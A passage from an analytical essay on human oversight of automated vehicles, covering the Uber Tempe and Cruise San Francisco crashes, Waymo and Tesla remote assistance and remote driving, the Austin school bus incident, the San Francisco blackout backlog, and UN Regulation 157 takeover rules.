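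*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), one of the experiments that the NTSB cites, tested this. Volunteers completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched the gauges for faults. The system was equally reliable throughout for some volunteers, while for others its reliability changed every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, those with the consistent system were much worse than the others at noticing the faults it missed. But when watching the gauges was their only task, people detected missed faults well with either system.

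The second result reflects badly on a decision Uber had made about five months before the crash. Until then, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and another to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat, so that it could put more cars on the road. The change gave that person a task besides watching the road and removed a colleague who might have noticed the phone.

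The experiment doesn't fully explain the operator's behaviour. The show was already playing before the car left Uber's garage, so her attention didn't gradually fade. She seems to have started her shift expecting not to be needed, and she broke a rule against phones.

But Uber had reason to know that operators broke the rule. Over about ten months, it caught 18 of them using phones. The true number was probably higher, because supervisors rarely looked at the camera recordings and usually did so only after somebody reported a violation. After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and installed a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. The camera system seems a better safeguard than a written rule because it detects inattention while there is still time to correct it.

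### A pedestrian thrown into the next lane

Cruise's taxi had nobody on board. Cruise (2024) published a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and a frequent critic of the robotaxi industry, combined the timelines from both in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

The taxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both drove across the junction towards a crosswalk that a pedestrian had entered against her signal. She crossed the taxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

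| Time from the taxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hit the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 s | She landed in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 s | The taxi began to brake and steer |
| 0 s | The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 s | The taxi stopped |
| 1.83 s | It moved off again, dragging her |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch in the wheel speeds triggered another stop |
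| 8.8 s | The taxi came to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided the pedestrian if it had begun to brake when she landed in its lane. A human driver would probably have hit her, because people need at least 1.1 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect. But Exponent also suggests that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had responded to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with its calculation, since the Nissan hit her about two seconds before the last moment when braking could have prevented the collision.

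Koopman points to an earlier mistake, when the taxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane. It sped up because the software predicted, correctly, that she would be out of the way by the time the taxi arrived. But California requires drivers to slow down or otherwise take care when somebody is in a crosswalk, and a slower car would have had more time when she came back into the lane. The software also did not account for the possibility that the Nissan might hit her, although the paths it predicted for the two were on course to meet.

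### Why the fallback did harm

After a collision, the software chose between several stopping manoeuvres based on what the taxi had hit and which part of the taxi made contact. If the front had hit a person, the taxi was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay there. After a side collision, it would pull over to the outermost lane to reach a minimal risk condition away from traffic.

The software worked out where the impact had occurred from the positions of nearby objects just before it. The pedestrian was lying so close to the bumper that the car's body blocked the lidar's view of everything but a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the taxi and classified the crash as a side collision.

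Along with the wrong classification, a map error contributed to the taxi's movement. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where a pullover should have ended, but the edge of that lane was wrong on the map. If either the impact location or the map had been right, the taxi would probably have stayed where it was.

Better recognition of the pedestrian as a person would not in itself have helped, because the software treated everything that wasn't a vehicle or another large object as a vulnerable road user when choosing a response. It had already allowed for the possibility that the taxi had hit somebody, but still made the taxi pull over.

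Unlike a Simplex fallback, the pullover wasn't safe from every state in which the software could start it. It was safe only if nobody was under or directly in front of the car, and Cruise's software didn't confirm this before moving the car. It relied on an estimate from the same sensors that had just lost the pedestrian. The car had already stopped, which was reasonably safe, and the pullover put it in a dangerous state.

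Koopman thinks Cruise may have preferred pulling over because its stalled taxis had blocked streets and drawn heavy criticism. A car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard, especially on a fast road or in front of a fire engine. But on this street, where the speed limit was 25 mph, waiting for a minute was much less dangerous than moving.

A check unrelated to pedestrian detection ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body resisted the taxi's motion and made one wheel turn more than the others, and the software stopped the taxi because of a suspected fault. Without that check, the taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet. Even so, the stop was gradual and took three seconds.

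### What the remote staff could do

Cruise had contractors in Arizona who could assist its taxis remotely. According to Koopman, they connected within five seconds of the impact, with slightly delayed video and sound. Notes from Cruise's own interviews say that one of them saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and could hear the bumps, and that another saw the taxi already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel couldn't confirm this because one of the two declined an interview and the other didn't reply. Fortune (2024) also reports that the investigation didn't establish exactly what the remote team saw.

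The remote staff had almost no chance to prevent the harm, because the taxi moved off 0.05 seconds after stopping, without needing permission. They could have helped only if the car had stayed stopped until they responded. A person who connected at five seconds, understood the scene in two and sent a stop command at once would have shortened the dragging by less than two seconds.

The remote team did have time to get help and pass on what it knew, but there is no sign that anyone at Cruise called the emergency services; a bystander did. Cruise first classed the crash as minor, based on the team's description. More than six hours passed before an engineer, using data held at the remote centre, told colleagues that the taxi had moved with the pedestrian underneath. Cruise then failed to explain this clearly to regulators, and California suspended the company's driverless permits.

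In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and updated their software to address the false side-impact finding and the map error, to which it attributed the pullover. The recall notice described the defect as an attempt to pull over after a crash when the car should stay put, and the new software was meant to keep the car stationary in a case like this one. The update changed only what the car does after a collision, so it didn't make the car slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk or brake earlier when somebody landed in its lane.

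### A separate checker for driverless cars

The two failures were nearly opposite. In Tempe, the car should have braked, and nothing independent of the planner had the power to make it. The San Francisco car's fallback moved it when it should have stayed still, using a wrong estimate of where the pedestrian was.

Koopman has long argued that automated cars need a separate checker. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016), he and Wagner proposed a split like that of Simplex, in which a simpler safety function monitors the complex driving software and can shut it down. His review of the Cruise crash recommends a different near-term measure, keeping a human safety driver in the car for longer. After Tempe, a safety driver seems a weak safeguard unless somebody also monitors the driver.

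The Tempe crash is strong evidence for having a checker. Uber's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software failed to identify her correctly and predict her path. A checker wouldn't have needed to identify her. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software located an object partly in the car's lane, about 28 m ahead. Braking at 9 m/s², the car needed about 21 m to stop, so a checker that braked for any object in the lane could have prevented the collision if the brakes had taken hold within about a third of a second.

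The main objection is that such a checker would also brake for plastic bags, steam and sensor errors, and that drivers behind would run into the car. Uber introduced its one-second delay because of this concern. Before the Tempe crash, other vehicles had hit Uber's test cars from behind in 25 of their 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode. These collisions don't clearly support the objection, because the NTSB doesn't attribute them to unnecessary braking and cars with human drivers get hit from behind too.

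The objection can be made more precise. For a given distance driven, suppose a checker prevents n serious collisions that would each do harm H. It also brakes hard without reason f times, each with a probability q that another vehicle hits the car from behind and does harm h. The checker reduces total harm if

nH > fqh

Suppose a checker brakes 100 times without reason for every pedestrian it saves, and 2% of those stops lead to a rear-end crash. It then causes two rear-end crashes for each pedestrian saved, which is worthwhile because most rear-end crashes do far less harm than hitting a pedestrian at 39 mph. At 10,000 false stops per pedestrian saved, it would cause 200 crashes and be much harder to justify. The objection is therefore sound in principle, but whether it rules out a particular checker depends on how often the checker stops falsely and how often those stops cause crashes,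 which companies would have to measure and publish.

After Uber removed the delay, it reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because Uber was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, a much easier environment than a 45 mph road at night.

A checker can slow the car gently while the danger is uncertain, though both sides of this argument tend to assume that it must brake hard or do nothing. In Tempe, the car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from the point of collision. Ordinary braking at 2 m/s² from there would have made it arrive about a second later, at 23 mph instead of 39, and the pedestrian would probably have walked clear. Even when gentle braking proves unnecessary, it gives drivers behind much more time to react than an emergency stop. An object whose classification keeps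 changing as it nears the car's path would be a sensible trigger.

A braking checker would have done less for the pedestrian in San Francisco. It might have reduced the force of the first impact, but it couldn't have prevented the dragging if it relied on the same lidar, which had almost no view of her. The taxi needed a veto on moving off. A simple rule could require the car to stay still after a collision with anything that might be a person, until a human has looked and given permission. The checker would only have to detect that a collision had happened, which Cruise's taxi did correctly.

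This rule would sometimes leave a car blocking a street after hitting a traffic cone. With staff connecting in about five seconds, the delay should usually be short, and I think it is worth accepting. If the connection failed, the car would have to wait for someone to reach it, and Cruise's support staff took 10 to 15 minutes to arrive that night.

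## Waymo and Tesla: robotaxis helped by people far away

Cruise's remote staff had almost no chance to help, because the taxi moved off without waiting for them. Other robotaxi companies also have remote staff, but give them different amounts of authority. Waymo's staff answer questions that the car sends them, and the car may reject their answers. Tesla's staff may also drive the car remotely at up to 10 mph.

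SAE International calls Waymo's method remote assistance, in which a distant person gives information or advice to a vehicle that keeps driving itself. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. All except Tesla replied that these staff don't drive the vehicles. At the trucking company Aurora, for example, remote staff have no way to steer or brake a truck, and the software follows their suggestions only if it finds a safe way to do so, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026).

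### What the staff may do

Waymo's reply to the senator describes how a request works:

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a question. Software passes it to a free agent who is certified for that type of question.
2. The car stays in control while it waits, and usually resolves the question before anyone answers.
3. Otherwise the agent answers the question or suggests a path around an obstacle.
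4. The car's ADS decides whether to use the advice. In one case, it delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it.
5. The agent returns to a pool and waits for a question from another car.

The whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Waymo has also built a tool that comes closer to remote driving. If a car stops beside the shoulder of a fast road but is still partly in the traffic lane, a specially trained agent can move it forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

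Tesla's operators have more options, according to its reply. They can advise the car, change its path or destination, restart its systems and move it a short distance forwards or backwards. If none of this works, they may drive it. Tesla says in one place that they can take over only at 2 mph or less and in another that the car must be stationary. The ADS must grant them access, and it caps the speed at 10 mph.

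| Right | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| To propose | An agent, when the car sends a question | An operator, when the car or a passenger requests help |
| To command | The ADS, or an agent using the 2 mph tool | The ADS, or an operator at up to 10 mph |
| To veto | The ADS can reject advice | The ADS can refuse the operator access |
| To take over | Nobody, apart from the 2 mph tool | An operator, as a last resort |

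Tesla allows remote driving so that an operator can move a badly placed car without waiting for a police officer or a Tesla employee to reach it. This is a real advantage, given how long Cruise's support staff took to reach its taxi.

Neither company expects its remote staff to watch cars that are driving normally. This avoids the problem of the Uber operator in Tempe, who had to stay alert through hours in which nothing happened. But a remote agent first sees a scene when the car's request arrives, and has a few seconds to understand it. Waymo assesses its agents on handling time as well as correctness, which may encourage them to hurry. The arrangement also depends on the car detecting its own uncertainty. If the software assigns high confidence to a wrong decision, it sends no request, and no remote agent is watching.

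### Delay matters more to a driver than to an adviser

Video from the car takes time to reach a remote person, and the reply takes time to travel back. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) collects the companies' figures for this delay, or latency, in one direction:

| Company | One-way delay |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms |
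| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back to it |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not disclosed |

Markey's office criticises Waymo for the slower connection to its agents in the Philippines, who make up about half of the total. This criticism seems weak for remote assistance. If an agent takes five seconds to read and answer a question, another 0.2 seconds for the round trip hardly matters, provided the car keeps checking its surroundings. The office itself notes that nobody has established how much delay makes remote assistance dangerous. Its complaint that these agents hold Philippine rather than American driving licences is stronger, because an agent may have to interpret a local traffic rule, although Waymo says it trains them in those rules.

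The office cites research suggesting that even a 300-millisecond delay can be dangerous in remote driving. Delay matters most for Tesla, the only one of the seven companies that allows remote driving in service.

We can estimate the effect by assuming a round trip of 0.5 seconds, which is twice Waymo's one-way figure for its overseas staff. Suppose an obstacle appears in front of a car that an operator is driving at 10 mph, or 4.47 m/s. The image and the braking command together spend 0.5 seconds in transit and the operator needs one second to react, so the car travels 4.47 × 1.5 = 6.7 m before it starts to brake. With braking at 5 m/s², the results at different speeds are:

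| Speed | Before braking | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 1.3 m | 0.1 m | 1.4 m |
| 10 mph | 6.7 m | 2.0 m | 8.7 m |
| 30 mph | 20.1 m | 18.0 m | 38.1 m |

A low speed limit therefore shortens the stopping distance considerably. At 10 mph, the connection delay adds 2.2 m and the operator's reaction time adds 4.5 m. An onboard braking system that reacted within 0.1 seconds would stop the car in 2.4 m, so keeping such a system active while a person drives remotely would help more than a faster connection.

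### Three crashes under Tesla's remote operators

Companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) quotes Tesla's own descriptions of three crashes that happened while an operator was driving remotely:

| Date and place | What happened | Speed |
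|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The car would not move forward. The operator took over, accelerated, turned left, mounted a curb and hit a metal fence. | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | The person on board asked for help with navigation. The operator took over and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site. | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | The car had stopped on a dead-end road. While it was getting remote help, it went onto a grassy slope, and the operator hit a hidden tree stump. | 2 mph |

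Neither Austin car was carrying passengers, but both had a safety monitor on board. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* (2026) reports that the monitors were behind the wheel. Each was much better placed than the operator to see the fence or the barricade. The published descriptions don't explain why the monitors didn't stop the cars, or mention whether they tried.

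Delay may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, at least in Houston. A car at 2 mph needs only about 1.4 m to stop, and Tesla described the stump as hidden, so the operator probably didn't know it was there. Tesla's speed limit reduced the damage but didn't prevent the crashes, and a car at 9 mph has about 20 times the kinetic energy of one at 2 mph.

Tesla lists several conditions for remote driving, including a good connection, a vehicle in working order, and limits on speed and acceleration. It does not mention automatic braking for obstacles. When the operator drove into a metal fence, either nothing on board was checking the path or the check failed.

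Electrek points out that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, which is true by definition because a successful intervention doesn't produce a crash report. Three of Tesla's 22 reports involved remote driving, which is a lot for something Tesla calls a rare last resort. But nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate for remote driving without knowing how often its operators do it.

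### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin to pick up students. It was heading west on a street with no central divider, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals and stay stopped. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs what followed from video:

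1. An empty Waymo car, travelling east, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed in the eastbound lane next to the Waymo car.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

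Nobody was hurt. In Waymo's terms, the agent gave advice and the ADS made the decision. But the car had already stopped correctly, and the agent's one-word answer had the effect of a command to go because it removed the car's reason for staying there.

The right to reject an answer is worth little when the question concerns the very fact that the software couldn't establish. To see why, write p for the probability that the software gives to the signals being active, and r for the probability that the agent answers correctly. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active becomes:

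p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]

Waymo doesn't disclose how its software weighs an answer, so these numbers are illustrative. If the software is 90% sure that the signals are active and the agent is right 99% of the time, a "No" reduces that probability to about 8%. If the software acts on whichever possibility is more likely, it will accept the answer unless it was already at least 99% sure that the signals were active, in which case it would have had no reason to ask.

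A better rule would account for how bad each mistake is. Suppose illegally passing a bus is, on average, 1,000 times as bad as waiting a little longer. The car should then move only if the probability of active signals is below about 0.1%. With the same agent, one "No" is enough only if the software already considered it at least 91% likely that the signals were off. Otherwise the car should wait or get a second opinion. Two independent "No" answers could justify moving even if the software was much less certain beforehand, although agents who watch the same poor video may make the same mistake.

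Waymo's examples of its software refusing advice involve paths that have become physically unsafe, as with the cyclist. That kind of check doesn't protect against a false statement about a traffic signal, so it could have worked perfectly in Austin, where the road ahead may have been clear, without preventing the error. Markey's office rightly cites the event as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The office also wonders whether the agent lacked a US licence or had a slow connection, but both are unlikely because the agent was in Novi, Michigan, a state where Waymo has one of its US centres.

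The agent may not have realised that answering "No" would move the car. Waymo could separate the question about the lights from permission to proceed, as the factory cell separates resetting a stop from restarting the arm. Someone would then have to consider whether children might be crossing.

### The recall and the investigations

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for months by then, but for a different reason. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the earlier cases to a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the ADS predicted what other road users would do. A car would stop for a bus, calculate that it might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the road. The fault Waymo described was in the software's own calculation and involved no remote agent.

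Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a correction that stopped the software from prioritizing clearing the road over waiting for the bus. It formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions. The correction could not protect a car that received a wrong answer about whether the bus had its signals on.

On 20 November, the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students were getting on and off buses. Waymo refused, the district told CBS News in *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The district knew the bus timetable but had no authority to order the cars off the road.

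Waymo defends its record by comparing it with that of human drivers, who committed more than 10,000 school bus violations a year in the district, according to CBS News in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimates that Waymo's cars are perhaps ten times worse than people. Because Austin has far more human drivers than robotaxis, the comparison needs the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, not the raw totals. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for its number of encounters and a description of how remote assistance helps to decide whether a car may proceed.

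On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation, called a recall query, into whether the correction had worked. NHTSA noted that "a majority of incidents" happened after Waymo had finished installing the correction, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times's *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation depends on somebody recording the violation. Austin has enforcement cameras on its buses, but reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to be watching, as Koopman notes.

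The NTSB published a preliminary account in March 2026 but has not yet published a probable cause. It expected its investigation to take 12 to 14 months, which would mean finishing in early 2027. The NTSB can recommend changes but can't order them, while an NHTSA investigation can lead to a mandatory recall.

### When many cars need help at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes requested confirmation first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), these requests created a backlog, and the slow responses added to congestion on already overcrowded streets.

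According to the county transportation authority (SFCTA), which reported on a later city hearing, at least three Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo apologised at the hearing. The surge had also slowed the company's answers on the hotline that police and firefighters use to get a car moved.

Two months later, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for about 3,000 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). This can be plenty on an ordinary day. If each car needed an agent 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 30 cars would need one at any moment, and the number would almost never reach 70. But a blackout affects all the cars in an area together. If 5% of the fleet needed help at once, the 70 agents would have 150 cars to help.

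Once requests arrive faster than agents can answer them, the queue keeps growing. Suppose 20 agents are available for the city and each request takes 30 seconds, so they can answer 40 a minute. If 60 arrive every minute, 600 cars are waiting after half an hour, and the last one will wait 15 minutes. Each car that stops may also block others, which then send requests of their own.

A fallback that is safe for one vehicle may be unsafe for a fleet. Waiting at a dark junction is a cautious choice for a single car, but a street full of waiting cars is dangerous for anybody who needs an ambulance. Some of the robotaxis were blocking each other, and Stanford CIS points out that staff may have to move certain cars before others can leave. This is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate problem.

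Waymo eventually used a different kind of authority, ordering its fleet to pull over and park and then bringing the cars back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That seems fair, because the company could see the queue growing and no individual car could. eWEEK's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* reports that Waymo blamed the gridlock mainly on the size of the outage and the number of dark signals. That may be true of the city's traffic as a whole, but it doesn't excuse the blocked fire engines.

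Waymo then began updating its software to give its cars information about regional power cuts. If this lets the cars cross dark junctions with fewer requests to remote staff, some authority moves from the staff back to the planner. That should shorten the queue of requests, but it also removes a human check at junctions where the software used to request one. Zoox, another robotaxi company, said in its reply to Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can bring in more people or take cars out of service before the staff are overwhelmed.

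Tesla's remote driving might help clear a few badly placed cars, but it would be a poor way to handle a blackout, because an operator who is driving one car can't respond to requests from the others.

### How often do the cars need help?

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene. His office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. Waymo calls the raw number immaterial, partly because its cars resolve most questions before an agent replies. It also treats detailed figures as trade secrets. A total would be hard to interpret, since some requests are only about whether a passenger has left the car dirty.

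The staffing figures don't establish the rate of requests either, because a small number of agents could handle frequent ones. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, or 24,000 miles an hour. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 agents could answer 8,400 an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles driven. The true rate may be far lower.

Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the main question is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. Waymo has good evidence on crashes. Over 127 million miles, it reports 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas, and its remote staff were available during those miles. If the combination is that much safer, needing help is no more scandalous than a pilot needing air traffic control. Miller (2026), in *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous*,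 also wants people to discuss the partnership between humans and automated vehicles openly.

Remote staff can also do things that no car can. In January 2026, a Waymo car braking from 17 mph hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica. It stopped in its lane almost at once. An agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the curb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The child reported minor injuries. This was the right order, whereas Cruise's taxi moved before anyone had checked on the pedestrian. Given what happened with Cruise, it is worrying that Waymo says in its reply that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision "with or without" a person's confirmation. Waymo would need to explain how a car first makes sure that nobody is underneath it.

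Crash statistics don't capture most wrong answers, because most do no harm. There also won't always be outside cameras to record them, as there were on the bus in Austin. If agents gave 10,000 answers a day that affected the driving and one in 1,000 was wrong, ten cars a day would be acting on false information. Markey asked for the share of remote sessions in which a person's input changed the car's plan, which is close to the figure we need. The objection that many requests are trivial doesn't apply to that number. A company could publish it, along with the share of those answers that were wrong, without revealing how its software works.

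## Road vehicle law: who must be able to take control, and how fast

Waymo and Tesla largely decided for themselves how much authority to give their remote staff. Lawmakers have begun to specify who must be able to override a car, who may stop it without driving it, and how long the car must wait for a person who doesn't respond. They disagree about whether a person must have final authority.

The rules on taking control depend largely on whether the person has to watch the road. Under UN Regulation No. 171, an automated driving system (ADS) may let the driver disengage from driving, but Level 2 driver assistance may not.

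### Overriding an automated lane keeping system

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane for long periods without input from the driver, who must remain available to take over. These systems may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The first version limited them to 60 km/h, and the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h.

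Overriding the system is different from switching it off. In an override, the driver's input takes priority over the system's steering or speed control while the system is still active. Whether the system then switches off depends mainly on the driver's hands:

| What the driver does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Turns the wheel with enough force for long enough | The driver's steering takes priority, and the system switches off |
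| Brakes harder than the system while holding the wheel | The driver's braking takes priority, and the system switches off |
| Brakes harder than the system with no hands on the wheel | The car slows as the driver wants, but the system keeps steering and asks the driver to take over |
| Turns on the indicator | The system asks the driver to take over |
| Uses the off switch | The system switches off, but the design must ensure that the driver is steering at that moment |

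Braking is poor evidence that a driver is ready to steer. If braking alone switched the system off, a driver who braked with their hands off the wheel would leave nobody steering. HAVEit's interlocked transitions guarded against the same error.

The force needed to override the steering varies with the driver's attention. The system treats the driver as attentive if it confirms that they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or moving their head mainly for the driving task. A manufacturer can therefore let a light pull override the steering when the driver is watching the road, but not when a sleeping driver slumps against the wheel.

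### When the car may refuse

United Nations Regulation 157 limits the driver's ability to override the system, although its introduction says the driver can do so at any time. The system may weaken or suppress any driver input that it predicts would cause an imminent collision. A collision counts as imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² can't avoid it. During an emergency manoeuvre, the system may also delay switching off until the danger has passed. The manufacturer may set different rules for overriding and switching off after a severe failure, but it must declare them and have them assessed.

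These exceptions give the car a veto over the driver in the most dangerous moments. Like Airbus's hard limits, the veto protects against driver error but does harm when the sensors are wrong. If the car falsely detects a motorcycle in the next lane, the wheel could barely respond when the driver swerves around a fallen ladder. The regulation permits the veto but doesn't require it, so two approved cars may respond differently to the same swerve.

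The car must at least record each time it reduces or suppresses the driver's input. The timestamp only has to be accurate to within one second, and a car at 130 km/h travels 36 m in that time. The recorder must also preserve the order of events, so investigators could establish that the car reduced or suppressed the driver's input before a crash, but perhaps not how long before.

Once the system is off, the car must not switch automatically to another function that keeps steering or controlling the speed, because the driver might think the car was still doing all the driving. Automatic emergency braking must stay on.

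### Ten seconds to respond

When the system needs the driver back, it issues a "transition demand". The United Nations sets out what follows:

1. The car shows a visual warning and adds a sound, a vibration or both.
2. The system keeps driving. It may slow down, but it generally may not stop unless traffic or an obstacle requires it.
3. After four seconds at the latest, the warning becomes stronger and includes something the driver can feel.
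4. The system hands over when the driver takes hold of the wheel and is attentive, or overrides it in one of the ways described above.
5. If the driver hasn't responded, the system begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, ten seconds after the demand at the earliest. It turns on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s². The driver can still take over while the car is braking.
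6. After stopping, the system switches off, and the car may not move again without manual input.

The last step is a restart rule like the one in the factory cell. The rule would have forbidden the movement that dragged the pedestrian in San Francisco, if the Cruise car's first stop had counted as a minimum risk manoeuvre.

For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the system must ask early enough to stop before the exit if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 m in ten seconds and another 163 m while braking, so it has to ask at least 524 m ahead. An unexpected obstacle leaves much less time, as a comparison with the minimum range of the forward sensors shows:

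| Speed | Distance in 10 s | Minimum sensor range | Time to cover that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 46 m | 2.8 s |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 90 m | 3.2 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 150 m | 4.2 s |

A car with the minimum sensor range could reach a stationary lorry long before the ten seconds were over, so it has to brake by itself. At 130 km/h, braking at 5 m/s² takes 130 m, which leaves the system about half a second to react. The ten seconds are useful only if the system can keep driving safely until they end. A severe failure may prevent this, so the system is then allowed to begin the minimum risk manoeuvre at once.

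The system must also check that the driver is available to take over. It issues a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt. An available driver must have met at least two criteria, such as blinking or deliberately moving the head, within the last 30 seconds. A driver who falls asleep just after meeting them could therefore go unnoticed for 30 seconds. The car could then sound a warning for 15 seconds before issuing the transition demand, and wait another ten before it began to stop. At 130 km/h, it would travel almost 2 km in those 55 seconds. This delay is acceptable only because the system is still doing all the driving.

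### How long drivers take

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured how long drivers take to resume control when nothing is urgent. They put 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 mph and repeatedly asked them to take over. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when the drivers had nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds when they were reading a magazine. The slowest responses took 25.8 and 21.0 seconds respectively. Ten seconds is therefore enough for a typical driver, but some who are awake and willing will not have taken over by the time the car starts to brake.

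Other experiments have found shorter times, largely because many put drivers in an emergency. Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. However, when Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds before reaching an obstacle, those with five seconds reacted sooner but less well.

Drivers also need time to steer steadily after they take hold of the wheel. Merat and colleagues (2014) handed control back to drivers in a simulator, either at regular intervals or after they had looked away from the road for some time. In both cases, the drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A driver can thus satisfy Regulation 157 by holding the wheel and looking ahead, well before they are driving normally. The drivers in these experiments also knew they were being tested, which probably made them more alert than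 a commuter would be after many uneventful trips.

Giving drivers longer to take over would prevent unnecessary motorway stops when they are slow to respond. A longer wait seems reasonable when the system is working and has only reached a planned exit, provided that it issues the request earlier. When a sensor is failing, a longer wait means relying longer on a system that has just reported a fault. The regulation sensibly sets ten seconds as the minimum wait before a stop and exempts severe failures, but it lets the manufacturer define which failures are severe.

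### The UN rules of June 2026

Regulation 157 covers one kind of system on one kind of road. On 24 June 2026, a forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted two versions of rules for automated driving systems in general. One is a global technical regulation, for countries including the United States. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), signatories should begin the process of adopting all or part of this regulation, but may decline if they explain why in writing.

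The other is a UN Regulation for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) received it on 28 July and notified those countries two days later. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can't take effect before late January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said it would take effect about a month after the vote, which doesn't fit this procedure.

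The rules keep a role for a "fallback user", the person who must take over from certain systems. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and technology companies in the US, reports that the draft global regulation requires the car to continuously assess whether this person is "awake" and "correctly seated" before handing over control. In its comments on the draft, the Alliance supports the principle but asks for clearer definitions and warns that glasses and poor light can interfere with the cameras.

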